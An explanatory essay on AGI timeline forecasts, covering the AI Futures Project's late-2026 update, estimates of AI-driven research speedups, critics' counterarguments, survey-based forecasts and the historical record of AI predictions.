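The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now thought this would probably happen in 2027, as in the scenario. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI.

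One estimate based on METR's figures is that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. The number makes sense if the causes of the speedup multiply. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

This surprised them, because in August their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. They therefore kept only those of the model's thousands of possible futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They also tried several simpler extrapolations.

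| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
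| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives later dates when the futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth.

Most of the methods behind these dates rely on Anthropic's index, its staff's reports or METR's interpretation of them, so an error in those sources would shift several dates at once. The agreement between the dates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

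In August, the group published a simpler calculation that shows how sensitive such dates are to assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He assumed that the gain, meaning the multiple minus one, doubled every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

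An earlier METR study found that AI had made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 adds almost five doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey that April, gives a date of September 2027.

### Replies to the November forecast

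Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. He calculates that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast, with no change in the help from AI. He thinks experiment compute almost certainly did grow faster, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

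If he is right, AI assistance would have to explain a factor of only about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Companies may have added the extra compute because AI got better, which would still make AI an indirect cause. But the supply of chips limits how long a company can keep increasing experiment compute at that rate.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers anywhere near ten times as fast. If AI made them even seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. His figures fit a rule in which making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

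OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, an older model. By the same rule, that corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3, and to overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures probably understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The question still seems better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would give up.

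He adds that Google DeepMind appeared to have fallen behind in 2026 and then released models that competed with the best. If better internal models were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker ones should not have caught up.

Naam similarly attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its rivals. He accepts that progress is exponential but thinks the forecasts start from the wrong point. He calculates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too long for real research, a gap of about seven doublings.

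AI progress showed signs of accelerating before anyone attributed this to feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. Todd wrote that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. New training methods can therefore produce a burst of progress that looks like feedback but may end once developers have fully used those methods.

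Even people who expect fast progress disagree about how fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks people are broadly right to move their forecasts earlier, and that many should have done so months before METR's report, though he worries that some are overreacting. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small circle whose premises remain hotly contested.

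The public evidence supports a real acceleration in Anthropic's test scores. It is much weaker on how much of that acceleration AI caused, and weaker still on whether the effect will compound. A superhuman AI researcher would not yet be AGI, but Lifland and colleagues expect one to lead quickly to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, which they give a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines mostly dispute the step from a superhuman AI researcher to this broader AI. They think AI will need data from other fields that faster AI research can't supply. METR's report has no evidence about that.

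### Current forecasts

Several larger groups also forecast AGI, each with its own definition. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about two kinds of system. A "weakly general" system must pass a conversation test, a pronoun test and a school mathematics exam, and play an old video game. To meet the stricter definition, a system must pass a longer and tougher conversation test and harder exams, solve coding problems, and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

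The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the wording of the question moved the median date by decades.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
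| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in non-physical work | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |
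| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of all occupations | 50% by 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

These dates can't simply be averaged, because they refer to different events and depend on different conditions. An automated coder could exist years before AI that can replace a nurse or assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median of 2050 applies only if it does. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median is later. AI Futures assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows down, although it is campaigning for a slowdown. If governments or companies agreed to one, a later date would not show that the forecasts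 had been wrong.

A median also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. In August Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030. The two work at the same organisation and use the same model, and they mainly disagreed about how long progress might take if it turned out to be slow.

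### AGI predictions since the 1950s

Some of AI's founders expected success far too early. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of AI's central problems in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to solve most of the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

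Like the quotations about flight and fission, these are a biased sample, because people repeat them for being wrong. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach the level of an adult human. The median answer was about fifty years, or 2022. That was still too early, but it was a sober estimate from people whom later writers often describe as carried away.

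Recent forecasts of measurable progress have mostly been too low, including those for mathematics and revenue and Cotra's forecast of time horizons. In the forecasting exercise for 2025 that Epoch reviewed, the median forecaster expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached about $30 billion. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

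Confident forecasts that AGI would arrive soon have also failed. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *AI 2027* has a better record, but in August 2026 the *AI 2027* team judged that events had moved only 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario.

Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will score on benchmarks and still expect AGI too early, if an AI with a high score can do less of a job than they assume. Someone who raises every AI forecast because benchmark forecasts were too low is assuming, without checking, that benchmark scores show how much of a job AI can do.

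Experts have moved their predictions earlier in successive surveys. In 2022 AI Impacts found a median date of 2060 for machines that could do every task, and a year later the median was 2047. No discovery in that year obviously justified a 13-year shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably changed what researchers could imagine as much as what they knew.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When its scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In November 2025 he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. By August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and that November he and his colleagues settled on 2027. Lifland's median for the same event, as quoted to Mowshowitz's readers, fell from about 2030 to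 2027 within three months.

Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, and most forecasters never publish their revisions. But forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date should move there now, so revisions in both directions are a good sign. The size of the revisions is less reassuring, because if one partly redacted report can shift a careful forecaster's median by three years, another could shift it back.

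### The case for a long wait

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders make the most detailed argument against early AGI. In 2023, they put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 below 1%. They define it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

| Condition | Probability |
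|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The world greatly expands its production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% |
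| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not prevent it | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The last five conditions alone reduce the chance to 38%, so even someone certain that the technology would work should not be certain of the date.

This method is known to produce later probabilities that tend to be too low, because people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier conditions have been met. For example, in a world that had already invented the algorithms for AGI, people would have huge incentives to build robots and power stations, and would have AI to help design them. The result also depends heavily on the second and third conditions. Raising their probabilities to 90% each brings the total to 5%. The third probability looks especially low now, because the cost of running a model of given ability has fallen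 quickly. Much of the estimate concerns robots and factories, so it is less relevant to AI that does only cognitive work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is important but expect its effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between new methods, the products that use them, and the slow changes that organisations make to use those products well. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

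"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in a hospital study. The paper also argues that AI can't learn many jobs from text or simulation alone, because organisations hold the necessary knowledge and will share it only as they gain experience with AI and come to trust it.

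This is a strong argument about when AI will change the economy, but a weaker one about when someone will build AGI, because a company could use a capable system in its own laboratory long before hospitals adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that the two questions can't be separated, because AI has to work in the real world to learn how to do real jobs. The answer then depends on how much of a doctor's or a manager's skill a model can acquire without years of supervised practice, which nobody has measured.

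Other critics think today's methods lack something essential. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, argues that language models have no real understanding of the physical world, no lasting memory and little ability to plan. Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away, partly because models can't keep learning from experience as a new employee does. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

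Critics of this kind have a mixed record. Many of them also doubted that language models could produce new mathematics, which the models have since done. But that success came in a field where a program can check every answer, and it hardly tests memory or the ability to learn on the job. The survey answers are also compatible with fairly early AGI, since developers add new methods as well as scaling up old ones, as they did in 2024 with reinforcement learning on reasoning.

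The possibility that current methods lack an essential idea still limits how confident anyone can be in an early date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that such an idea is missing and, if it is, a 10% chance that researchers will find it by 2030. Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2030 with nothing missing, the forecaster's overall probability for that date could not exceed 55%. Extrapolating trends in compute or test scores can't raise that limit, because those trends measure what current methods already do.
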